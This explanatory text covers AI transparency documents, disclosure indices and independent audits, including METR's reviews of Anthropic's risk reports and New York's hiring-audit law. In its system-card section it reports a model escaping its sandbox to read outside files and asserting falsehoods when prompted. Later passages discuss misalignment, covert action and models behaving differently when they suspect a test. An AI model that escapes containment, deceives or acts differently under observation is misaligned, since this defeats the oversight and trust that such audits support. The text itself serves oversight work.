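Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets in 2018, taking the idea from electronics, where manufacturers supply a datasheet with each component. In the datasheet, a dataset's creators explain why they built it, what it contains, how they collected and labelled it, which uses suit it and who maintains it. The bank's supplier could have learned from a datasheet for the 2024 loan records that a payment fault had caused thousands of missed direct debits.

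Margaret Mitchell and colleagues followed with model cards in 2019. A model card is a short summary of what a trained model is for, how developers tested it, how well it performed and where it falls short. Mitchell's team wanted developers to report results separately for different groups of people, which would reveal gaps like the one hidden by the supplier's 6.5% average. *MetaGAI* (2026) pairs model cards with Data Cards, a 2022 format for datasets, because users may be uncertain about the model, the data or both.

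In 2018, IBM researchers proposed supplier factsheets, modelled on manufacturers' declarations that a product meets certain standards. A factsheet describes an AI service for sale, which may contain several models. A factsheet would suit the bank, which bought its software and can't see how the supplier made it.

A system card describes a model together with its safeguards and other parts of the product. OpenAI published one for GPT-4 in 2023, and both OpenAI and Anthropic now publish them for major releases.

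Public registers list the algorithmic tools that public bodies use. In 2021, the UK government introduced a template for register entries, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. Each entry begins with a short plain-language summary and a contact address. A longer part covers who is responsible for the tool, why the organisation uses it, how staff use its output in decisions, what data and model it relies on, and its risks. The deployer writes the entry and can answer questions that a supplier can't, including many that Schmude and colleagues' participants asked about a system's purpose and who was responsible for it. The standard doesn't apply to private companies such as the bank.

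| Document | Function | Decision rationale | Development process | Communication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | suitable uses of the data | – | the data, in detail | – |
| Model card | uses, limits, test results | – | training data, in brief | – |
| Supplier factsheet | purpose, performance, safety | whether the service can explain its outputs | origin of data and models, testing | – |
| System card | capabilities, safeguards, failures | research on the model's reasoning | mostly testing | – |
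| UK register entry | purpose and scope | how staff use the output | owner, data, risk assessments | existence of the tool, contact details |

None of these documents can explain why the bank refused a particular applicant in March, because they predate the decision. They also do little for communication unless someone tells the applicant they exist.

### A frontier system card

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, is more than 200 pages long. It no longer describes the company's newest models, because Anthropic released version 5.2 in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

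Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos has looser safeguards and is for vetted users. A document about the model alone would be the same for both products, which is a good reason to document the whole system, including its safeguards.

| Section | Pages | What Anthropic reports |
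|---|---|---|
| Introduction | 11–13 | training data, crowd workers, usage policy, outside testing |
| Catastrophic risks | 14–44 | help with chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research, risks from misalignment |
| Cyber | 45–58 | ability to find and exploit software flaws, and how well the safeguards hold |
| Safeguards and harmlessness | 59–76 | answers to harmful and harmless requests, child safety, mental health, political bias |
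| Agentic safety | 77–89 | misuse of agents, and attacks that hide instructions in material an agent reads |
| Alignment | 90–138 | misbehaviour in tests and real use, honesty, the model's internals |
| Model welfare | 139–165 | the model's apparent attitudes to its own circumstances |
| Capabilities | 166–205 | scores in coding, science, professional work and other fields |
| Appendix | from 206 | interview questions and a blocklist for one test |

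Anthropic reports some unflattering findings. It raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" after incidents in cybersecurity tests made it less certain. An outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain it) to read files outside. The model was less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. When it judged the harm to be low, it was also more likely than they were to follow a system prompt that told it to assert something false. A bank planning a loan assistant would want to know that before writing its own system prompt.

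Anthropic discloses much less about development. The alignment section takes up 49 pages, but Anthropic describes the training data in less than a page, as a proprietary mix of public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data. It names its web crawler but gives no dataset names or sizes in that passage, and the table of contents lists no section on computing power, energy use or the number of users. When the earlier Fable 5 came out with a similarly long card, the newsletter article *Behold Mythos!* listed the model's parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed.

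A long card also needs corrections. Two days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 in June, Anthropic added a dated list of changes. Some fixed spelling, but others corrected the wrong product name on several charts and a result attributed to the wrong setting. Anyone who had already quoted the card could check the list to see whether their quotation was affected.

### A one-page card for the loan system

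The bank's system is simple enough for a single page. With the invented figures from earlier sections, its card could look like this:

| Heading | Entry | Dimension |
|---|---|---|
| System | personal loan scoring, version 4, in use since 1 March | function |
| Purpose | decides on personal loans of up to €20,000; not for mortgages, business loans or hiring | function |
| Method | score = 20 + 0.4 × income − 0.5 × debt, in thousands of euros; approval at 30 or more | function |
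| Performance | wrongly refuses 6.5% of good borrowers: 5% in group A (900 people tested), 20% in group B (100 people tested) | function |
| Limits | tests cover only people who received loans; credit records may be weeks out of date | function |
| Training data | the bank's past loans, including 2024; any missed payment counted as a default | development |
| Known problem | failed direct debits in 2024 made debt look riskier than it is; the supplier is retraining the model | development |
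| Responsibility | the supplier built the model; the bank's head of lending approved the cut-off | development |
| Your decision | the refusal letter lists the figures used and what would have changed the result | decision rationale |
| Human review | any applicant can ask for one; loan officers changed 9 of every 100 refusals they reviewed last year | communication |

The supplier has to provide the training data and the test results, while only the bank knows the cut-off and the results of its reviews. If the bank worries that applicants will tailor their answers to the formula, it could list the inputs and leave out the weights.

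The bank's lawyers would most like to shorten the performance entry. If they cut it to "Wrongly refuses 6.5% of good borrowers", it would still be true, and the card would still have an entry under every heading. A card can therefore look complete but lack the most important information, so counting the headings that developers have filled in can overstate how complete the documentation is.

### How the transparency index works

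The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the best-known attempt to measure disclosure by AI developers. Foundation models are large general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. No 2026 edition had appeared by early December 2026.

The indicators follow the supply chain:

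- 34 "upstream" indicators concern what went into the model, such as data, labour, computing power and energy.
- 30 "model" indicators concern the model and its release, including its architecture, capabilities, risks and safeguards.
- 36 "downstream" indicators concern what happens afterwards, such as usage, monitoring, usage policies and protection for whistleblowers.

For *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), Stanford CRFM asked 23 companies to each write a report on their flagship model. Seven agreed, or 30%, down from 74% a year earlier. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined. One company said that it didn't regard itself as an AI developer, and another that this kind of transparency wasn't appropriate for companies that sell to businesses.

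The index team chose six more companies because of their importance and compiled their reports from public documents. An AI agent built on Claude 4 searched for the same information. It missed information that people had found on an average of 8 indicators per company, but found additional information on 13. The researchers had to check its results because some of the material looked relevant but wasn't.

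Two researchers independently scored each of the 1,300 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 89.4% of them and settled the other 138 by discussion. Each company then had a week to respond to its initial score, and these exchanges raised scores by an average of 9.71 points.

| Company | Flagship model | 2024 | 2025 | Who wrote the 2025 report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | 64 | 95 | company |
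| Writer | Palmyra X5 | 56 | 72 | company |
| AI21 Labs | Jamba 1.6 | 75 | 66 | company |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | 51 | 46 | index team |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | 47 | 41 | company |
| Amazon | Nova Premier | 41 | 39 | company |
| OpenAI | o3 | 49 | 35 | company |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | – | 32 | index team |
| Meta | Llama 4 | 60 | 31 | company |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | – | 26 | index team |
| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3 | 55 | 18 | index team |
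| Midjourney | Midjourney V7 | – | 14 | index team |
| xAI | Grok 3 | – | 14 | index team |

The mean score was 40.69 out of 100, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. All the flagship models in the table are now old, so the scores are better evidence of what companies were willing to disclose in 2025 than of how well they document their current products.

### What companies disclose least

Companies earned on average 27% of the upstream points, 46% of the model points and 49% of the downstream points. The averages for narrower topics vary more:

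| Topic | Average share of points |
|---|---|
| Properties of the training data, such as size and languages | 15% |
| Usage data | 25% |
| Computing power, including energy and water | 26% |
| Impact, such as who uses the model and for what | 29% |
| How the company acquired its data | 31% |
| Risks | 32% |
| Release, such as versions and change logs | 69% |
| Acceptable use policy | 69% |
| Safeguards for those who build on the model | 75% |

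Eight companies scored zero for disclosing the properties of their training data, and only IBM named its licensed data sources. IBM and Writer were the only companies to disclose the computing power they used for the final training run. No company published detailed statistics on how much people used its flagship model.

Ten companies disclosed nothing about the energy, carbon emissions or water involved in training. Meta did report emissions, but the total depended on the counting method. It estimated 1,999 tons of greenhouse gases based on where the training took place, and zero after accounting for its purchases of renewable electricity.

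Companies disclosed test results more often than the details needed to judge them. Twelve of the 13 companies published results from tests of their model's capabilities, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat the tests. Four companies tested for risks before release and published the results when the model came out, but only IBM's risk tests were reproducible.

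No company adequately disclosed train-test overlap, meaning how many test questions were also in the training data. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. If 30 of the questions were in its training data and it got all of those right, it answered only 50 of the 70 new ones correctly, or 71%. A buyer cares about the 71%, because the buyer's questions will mostly be new to the model. Usually only the developer can calculate this figure, since nobody else has the full training data.

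Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their data, and that companies see computing power as a competitive advantage. Google told them that the amount of computation, combined with other details, could help competitors and "bad actors" reconstruct its approach. These reasons can't fully explain why companies withhold this information, because IBM earned all 34 upstream points. But IBM put the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at about $10 million, so it may have had fewer valuable secrets than a company at the frontier.

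### Open weights and open records

Companies with open-weight flagship models did not consistently score high, although people often treat open weights as a sign of transparency. The five companies in this group scored higher on average than the eight others, but IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81 while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30. Writer, which kept its weights closed, came second overall.

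Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI. Someone who downloads such a model can run and modify it, but can't see how the developer made it.

### What a score cannot show

Much of the fall in the mean score from 58 to 40.69 comes from changes in what the researchers measured and which companies they scored. In 2025 they kept only 9 of the 100 indicators unchanged, revised 36 and wrote 55 new ones, often with stricter requirements. A company could previously earn a point by describing its model's abilities in very general terms, but it now has to list the capabilities it specifically trained for. The four companies that appeared for the first time averaged 21.5, which also lowered the mean. The average for the nine companies scored in both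 years fell by only about 6 points.

Some companies became less transparent. In 2024, OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its compute provider and AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data, but neither company repeated its disclosure in 2025. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4. Google released its model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5 so late that British lawmakers questioned the delay, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025).

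The earlier rise from 37 to 58 is also hard to interpret because the researchers changed how they collected information. For the 2023 edition, they searched public sources themselves. For 2024, they asked companies to submit reports, and each company made new information public on an average of 16.6 indicators. Readers gained from these disclosures, which companies made partly because the researchers asked.

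Scores still depend heavily on the effort that companies put into reporting. Those that wrote their own reports in 2025 averaged 54, against 25 for the rest. Companies that write reports may also be more open in general, so Wan and colleagues compared the two groups on six indicators that depend on something public, such as a change log or downloadable weights. On these, the companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 points and the others 3.5. This gap is proportionally much smaller, which suggests that reporting itself accounts for a good part of the difference in overall scores. IBM, which scored 95, formatted almost all its answers like the examples the researchers had supplied, so its score partly reflects how carefully it filled in the form.

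A point also doesn't mean that a statement is true, because the researchers assessed whether a disclosure was sufficient and did not audit the company. A company could even earn a point without supplying the information. For example, a developer that trained its model in someone else's data centre could earn the energy point by stating that it didn't have the figure and naming the company that did. The scores in *Silent Updates* (2026), which cover what providers disclose after releasing a model, don't measure conduct either. The paper cautions that a low score reflects missing public evidence, not misconduct.

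Every indicator counts equally toward the total, so publishing terms of use earns a company the same one point as publishing a risk evaluation. All 13 companies earned the point for terms of use. Someone choosing a model for a bank can therefore ignore the total and look up the ten or so indicators that matter for lending, such as the risk evaluation, the versioning protocol and the data retention policy.

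The next edition may bring better results on training data. The EU's requirement to publish a summary of training content became enforceable in August 2026, and Wan and colleagues designed their data indicators to match the official template.

### Thousands of model cards

The index covers a few famous companies, but developers have published far more models on Hugging Face, usually with a page that serves as the model card. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) analysed 100 of these cards. More than 90% included the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements. About 60% mentioned uses the model wasn't suited to, and only about 20% covered interpretability.

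*AdaQE-CG* (2026) reports bleaker results. It measured how completely developers had filled in each field in a large collection of model and data cards, and found almost nothing in the model cards on safety, ethics or performance metrics. Language model cards made up 88% of the model cards and were the least complete. Data cards were much more complete, though mostly on technical matters.

The two studies conflict on performance, probably because they used different samples and different standards for what counts as an entry. For example, a card may mention a metric without giving a usable result. Both studies found that developers document technical details better than risks. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) summarises another analysis, which looked only at the ethical content of 256 cards. The most common themes were risky model behaviour, intended uses and ways of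 reducing risk, so developers who do write about ethics seem to choose useful subjects.

Some researchers instead study machine-readable records such as the AI bill of materials, a structured list of a model's components and properties that a buyer's software could check automatically. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) generated these records for models on Hugging Face. Almost all of them identified the model properly, but the fields drawn from model cards had the largest gaps, including those for datasets, limitations and safety. Only 19 records contained anything on energy consumption. According to the study, a completed field can also make the documentation look better than it is, because the description may be useless.

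Developers do better on questions based on legal requirements, at least for well-known models. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, scored 39 models from 13 providers on 21 questions about the documentation the EU AI Act requires. The mean score was 26.9 out of 42, or 64%, and scores ranged from 18 to 38. Apertus 70B, which Swiss AI designed with the Act in mind, scored highest.

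The *MÖVE* results also show how much a company's documentation can vary between products. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models scored 31 out of 42, as did two of Meta's small Llama 3.2 models. Both companies did much worse in the transparency index, which scored them on o3 and Llama 4. The questions differ, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but a buyer should read the card for the product it wants rather than rely on the company's reputation.

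A complete model card can also be wrong. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) cites earlier research that found a significant gap between the performance providers claimed and what others measured when they used the models. The bank can partly protect itself by testing a model on its own past applications before relying on the card.

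Several of these projects are building tools that use language models to write cards. These tools could fill many empty fields with little effort, because the information is often available in a paper or a code repository. They can't supply facts that nobody recorded, such as who approved a release and what they were worried about. Their fluent text may also hide these gaps, which readers would notice if the fields were left empty.

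### Agents and public bodies

Documentation of agents has similar gaps. Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025) compiled *The AI Agent Index*, the first public database of deployed agents, from public information and correspondence with developers. They found plenty of information on what agents could do and where people used them, but little on safety or how developers managed risks. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) documents each of 30 widely used agents in six categories, including autonomy and control, evaluation, and safety. A bank could use these categories as a checklist when a supplier offers it an agent.

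Many public-sector tools may have no public record. The UK government announced in February 2024 that its departments would have to use the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. In a March 2025 report, the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee noted that the standard's register had only 33 records as of that January. This count doesn't show how well officials had filled in the records, or what share of tools the register covered, which would require a full list of the tools in use. Departments could compile much of that list from their procurement contracts, but it would miss software built by their own staff.

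## How are disclosures checked and audited?

A company can fill in every section of a model card and still get the facts wrong. An audit is a structured check of a system, or of claims about it, by someone who is responsible for neither. An auditor of the bank's loan software would need a different test for each of the four dimensions.

### What an auditor can test

The auditor can check how the software functions by repeating the supplier's tests. The supplier claims that the software wrongly refuses 6.5% of good borrowers, so the auditor draws 1,000 repaid loans from the bank's files and runs them through the software. If the claim is right, the software should refuse about 65 of them, and the count will usually fall between 50 and 80. A count of 110 would suggest that the supplier tested easier cases, or that the bank's customers differ from the people in the supplier's test. The auditor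 has to choose the loans herself, because a supplier could leave out the hard cases.

This test covers only people who received loans. To learn about the others, the bank could approve 300 randomly chosen applicants just below the cut-off and wait to see who repays. It would lose money on some of them, but existing records cannot show how many rejected applicants would have repaid.

To check the reasons given for decisions, the auditor samples refusal letters, changes the inputs as each letter describes and reruns the application on the version of the system that made the decision. The applicant's letter said that an income of €50,000 would have been enough. With that income the formula gives 20 + 20 − 10 = 30, so the letter was accurate. The auditor should also change details that the letter leaves out, such as the postcode, since a letter can give one true reason and omit another.

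An auditor needs to check development records against the logs in both directions. She can pick dates from the logs and ask for the paperwork for the version then running, which exposes undocumented changes. She can also pick approvals from the paperwork and look for them in the logs, which may expose records written afterwards. She then interviews the people who signed to find out what they had seen. If the head of lending approved the cut-off without seeing the error rate for group B, the signature is little evidence of a proper review.

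The auditor has to test communication on people. She could show the refusal letter to 30 customers and ask them who made the decision and what they would do next. She should also call the number in the letter and ask for a review, because a clear letter doesn't help customers if nobody answers. Assessors using IEEE 7001 have the narrower job of checking a system against the standard's levels.

### How much an auditor can see

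| Access | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Public documents | whether the required disclosures exist and agree with each other | whether they are true |
| Queries to the system | how it behaves on the cases tried | rare behaviour, or how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test |
| Written reasoning, and versions without safeguards | what the model can do, and some of its stated intentions | whether the reasoning is faithful |
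| Weights | internal signs of a problem, and abilities that further training brings out | why the developers made their choices |
| Code, data and logs | how people built the system and how it behaved in real use | anything that nobody recorded |
| Staff | who knew about a problem, and why they accepted it | whether their account is right, unless other evidence supports it |

The bank's formula is simple enough to check with queries alone. If the software returns a score, an auditor who enters zero income and zero debt gets 20. An income of 10 with no debt gives 24, and a debt of 10 with no income gives 15. She now knows all three numbers in the formula, and a few more queries would confirm that it has no special rules.

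Auditors can't rule out rare dangerous behaviour in a large language model by querying it alone. Suppose a model behaves dangerously in one conversation out of 10,000. An auditor who tests 1,000 conversations has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong, and would need to test about 30,000 for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors also need access to a model's internals and information about how its developers built and tested it.

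Developers already grant some deeper access. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that outside testers in biology and cybersecurity received versions of GPT-5 with and without safeguards, and that several organisations could read the model's raw reasoning. For its open-weight gpt-oss models, OpenAI asked outsiders to review its methods rather than repeat its experiments, because few of them had the equipment to repeat them. OpenAI published which recommendations it adopted and why it rejected the others. Reviewing methods can reveal a badly designed experiment, but not a result that was recorded incorrectly.

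### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's claims about risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a long section on misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that severe hidden misalignment across a model's behaviour was very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the possible harm.

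In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) checked this argument for METR in October. They worked only from the internal version of the report, without the employee-like access that Anthropic announced that month. Anthropic could veto their review or redact any part of it, but made no redactions. The reviewers changed none of their conclusions after Anthropic commented.

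Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. They believed this mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of the safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

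A low rating that depends on limited capabilities has to be reassessed for each stronger model, and Anthropic released stronger models in September and November. If the rating had depended on good evidence that the training produces well-behaved models, more of the judgement might have carried over to the new models.

The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. These examples led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good security reasons for withholding them, but doing so made the public report more reassuring than the internal one.

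Anthropic's estimate of how much AI speeds up its own research also differed between the public and private versions. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic publicly described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it called a speed-up above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public wording was defensible, but "roughly 2" would have been more informative.

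That difference matters because Anthropic uses a threshold for automated research as an early warning. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's previous risk report, from February, and found that Anthropic had wrongly counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one. METR also thought the survey was too small, and its answer options too coarse, to provide much evidence about the overall risk. If METR had relied only on Anthropic's evidence, it would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk was very low. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests, and it expected Anthropic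 to revise the public report.

All three reviews accepted Anthropic's overall conclusion about risk but questioned an important part of its case. Reporting only that METR agreed would be accurate but would leave out most of what METR found.

### Letting assessors into the building

Anthropic and OpenAI now let outside evaluators work among their staff. In 2026, both companies signed a voluntary White House accord in which developers pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious users or competitors. Evaluators are meant to see this material and publish their reasoned conclusions. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), six METR staff have this access, and Anthropic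 can't veto what they publish.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November, names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Each has its own terms, and two have described theirs in some detail, Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and Transluce | OpenAI and Apollo Research |
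|---|---|---|---|
| Access | comparable to an employee's | a handful of models, their raw reasoning, selected tests and records | selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers |
| Scope | risk assessments | OpenAI's own alignment tests | whether models try to subvert human control |
| Length | ongoing | six weeks from early December | four months |
| Redaction | any non-public information | OpenAI may ask to remove non-public information | the same, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
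| Publication | no veto | nothing about models used only inside OpenAI | nothing from talks with staff, unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently |

All three assessors are allowed to tell readers when redactions have affected their conclusions. This is an improvement on the contracts OpenAI described a year earlier, which required the company's written approval before an assessor published anything.

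OpenAI's terms are still narrower than Anthropic's. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-level access in September. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the pilots but argues that they don't keep that promise. Researchers interviewed for NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) made the same complaint. Transluce agrees that its access isn't comparable to an employee's, but it can ask for more and will publicly report which requests OpenAI refused.

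The ban on publishing results about internal models is the most serious restriction, because it covers the kind of model behind the Hugging Face break-in, the kind outsiders have most reason to ask about. It helps that a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's full findings, but the committee belongs to the organisation being assessed.

The rule on staff conversations is easier to defend. An employee may misremember a test or repeat a rumour, so an assessor should look for confirmation before publishing what they say. But some of the most useful evidence, such as a worry that a manager dismissed, may exist only in conversation. Apollo Research can at least report that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions.

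Anthropic gives more access, but readers have seen little of what METR learned from it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates how much faster the company's models were improving. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. The assessment took eleven weeks and involved about fifteen staff interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as before, although anything from 1.3 to 3 times wouldn't have surprised it. Halfway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities.

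So the public has a number, a wide range around it and a table describing the kinds of evidence that aren't public. That is better than Anthropic's word alone, because METR can say when it disagrees. But readers have to trust METR's judgement, so METR's independence matters.

### Who pays the auditor?

Anthropic gave METR free use of its models for that assessment but did not pay it. METR doesn't depend on fees from Anthropic, since it reported in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. However, it does need access to companies, and Bot Mutiny notes that METR itself warned that criticising redactions could affect its future access. One member of the assessment team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

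Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR staff have friends at AI companies and share a research centre with some of those companies' employees, ties that could disqualify a financial auditor. METR is also small, and Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time. METR has previously said, in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, that it "has not intended to claim to have audited anything".

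Gyges is right that METR has no authority to make Anthropic hand over a document or delay a release. The charge that METR is too close to the company to criticise it is less convincing, because METR's reviews have called Anthropic's evidence inadequate and caught an error in the company's survey. But the current staff did those reviews under the current terms, and a future team might be more timid.

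Payment is a more direct problem at Accenture, the consulting firm that Anthropic also chose as an embedded evaluator. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay for the evaluation but has said that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Accenture also helps businesses deploy AI, so it has commercial reasons to stay on good terms with developers.

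Under a pooled fund, every large developer would pay in according to its revenue, and a separate body would choose and pay the auditor, so the auditor wouldn't lose money by writing a harsh report. An auditor might still hope for a job or a buyout from the developer. Mowshowitz notes that Goodfire, now one of OpenAI's four assessors, reportedly turned down an offer of more than $5 billion from the company. Waiting periods before an assessor may join the company would reduce the influence of a possible job, and OpenAI includes "cool off periods" in its protocols. A legal right of access would keep companies from shutting out assessors who criticise them.

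Auditors sometimes have to delay publishing their findings. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay makes sense for a security flaw that someone could exploit, but a fixed limit on its length would stop the company from using it to suppress an embarrassing result.

### New York City's hiring audits

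New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, makes audits compulsory for employers that use automated tools to screen candidates or choose whom to promote. An independent auditor must test the tool for bias within the year before its use. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

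The auditor calculates a selection rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. If a tool selects 80 of 200 men (40%) and 45 of 150 women (30%), the impact ratio for women is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. American employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but Local Law 144 does not set a minimum. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.75 and continue to use the tool, although publishing it might lead to a discrimination lawsuit under other laws.

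The audit doesn't test whether the tool picks good workers, and it doesn't cover age or disability. It can sometimes use data from other employers, so the ratio a company publishes may not describe what happened to its own applicants.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for these audits, as a job applicant might. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (about 3%).

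The other employers didn't necessarily break the law. Under the city's rules, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or lets it overrule human conclusions. A company that says its recruiters treat the score as one factor among several can decide for itself that it needs no audit. An outsider who finds no report can't tell whether the employer uses no such tool, has decided that the law doesn't cover its tool or is ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

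Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but employers with bad results also had a good reason to reconsider whether the law applied to them. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.6 risks a lawsuit, while the city's fines are at most $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of use can count as a separate violation, but the fines add up only if the city enforces the law.

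The city's enforcement was weak. In *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), the New York State Comptroller audited the city department responsible for enforcing the law. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department relied mainly on complaints and received only two in about two years. When the auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, three-quarters never reached the department.

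Relying on complaints is a poor way to enforce this law because applicants can't complain about software they don't know about. The city could fix much of this by requiring every large employer to file a short statement listing the hiring tools it uses and explaining why it considers any of them exempt. An inspector could then check a sample of the exemptions, and a missing audit for a tool not listed as exempt would suggest a violation.

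### What certificates leave out

A company can also have its management of AI certified against ISO/IEC 42001, a standard published in 2023. The standard sets requirements for managing AI, including who is responsible, how staff assess risks and effects on people, and how they correct problems. An outside certification body reads the company's procedures and checks whether staff follow them. Certificates normally last three years, with a shorter check each year. The company pays the certifier and decides which parts of its business the certificate covers.

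The certifier could ask the bank's supplier whether it has a procedure for measuring errors by group and look for proof that staff used it, but wouldn't normally test the model itself on 1,000 old loans. A supplier that follows a poor testing procedure might therefore get its certificate, and a buyer could easily mistake that certificate for approval of the product.

Before putting a high-risk AI system on the EU market, the provider has to establish through a conformity assessment that the system meets the AI Act's requirements. For credit scoring, hiring and most other uses on the Act's high-risk list, the provider does this assessment itself. It checks its own quality management and technical documentation, confirms that it built the system as the documents describe, signs a declaration and adds the CE mark. Outside organisations called notified bodies assess some biometric systems and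 AI in products such as medical devices that already need an outside check.

The CE mark on the bank's software will therefore mean that the supplier has declared its own product compliant. No outsider has to review the supplier's file before that declaration, though authorities can ask for it later and punish a false declaration.

Neither procedure checks whether the bank gave one applicant the true reason for her refusal, or whether she understood the letter. They also largely miss what the bank does after buying the software, such as raising the cut-off. An auditor would have to go to the bank to check any of this.

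### Trust, but verify

California's approach to frontier developers combines self-regulation with some official checking. According to *Trust but Verify*, a November report for the Carnegie Endowment by Scott Singer and colleagues, the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices because they have most of the expertise, and public bodies are then supposed to verify the companies' claims.

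California is further along on trust than on verification. Under SB 53, the state receives incident reports, confidential summaries of risks from internal use and tips from protected whistleblowers, and the attorney general can seek penalties for materially false statements about catastrophic risk. These measures help once something has gone wrong or somebody has spoken up, but none provides for an inspector to repeat a test that reportedly went well. Singer and colleagues therefore want California to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem".

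Only one of the three state frontier laws requires outside audits:

- **California:** no. A large developer must disclose how far outside evaluators took part in its risk assessments, but it can comply by reporting that none did.
- **New York:** no.
- **Illinois:** yes, every year for large developers, starting in 2028.

Even the Illinois audit is limited, because each developer writes the safety framework it must follow. An auditor can find that a company kept all its promises even if those promises were too weak.

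Checking disclosures also requires people who can tell a good safety test from a bad one, and companies and governments compete to hire them. Since working on the Carnegie report, one contributor has joined Anthropic, another has joined OpenAI, and a third has joined the California office that receives the incident reports. Waiting periods for officials would reduce conflicts of interest but would also make the state's jobs harder to fill.

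## What does disclosure achieve, and what does it cost?

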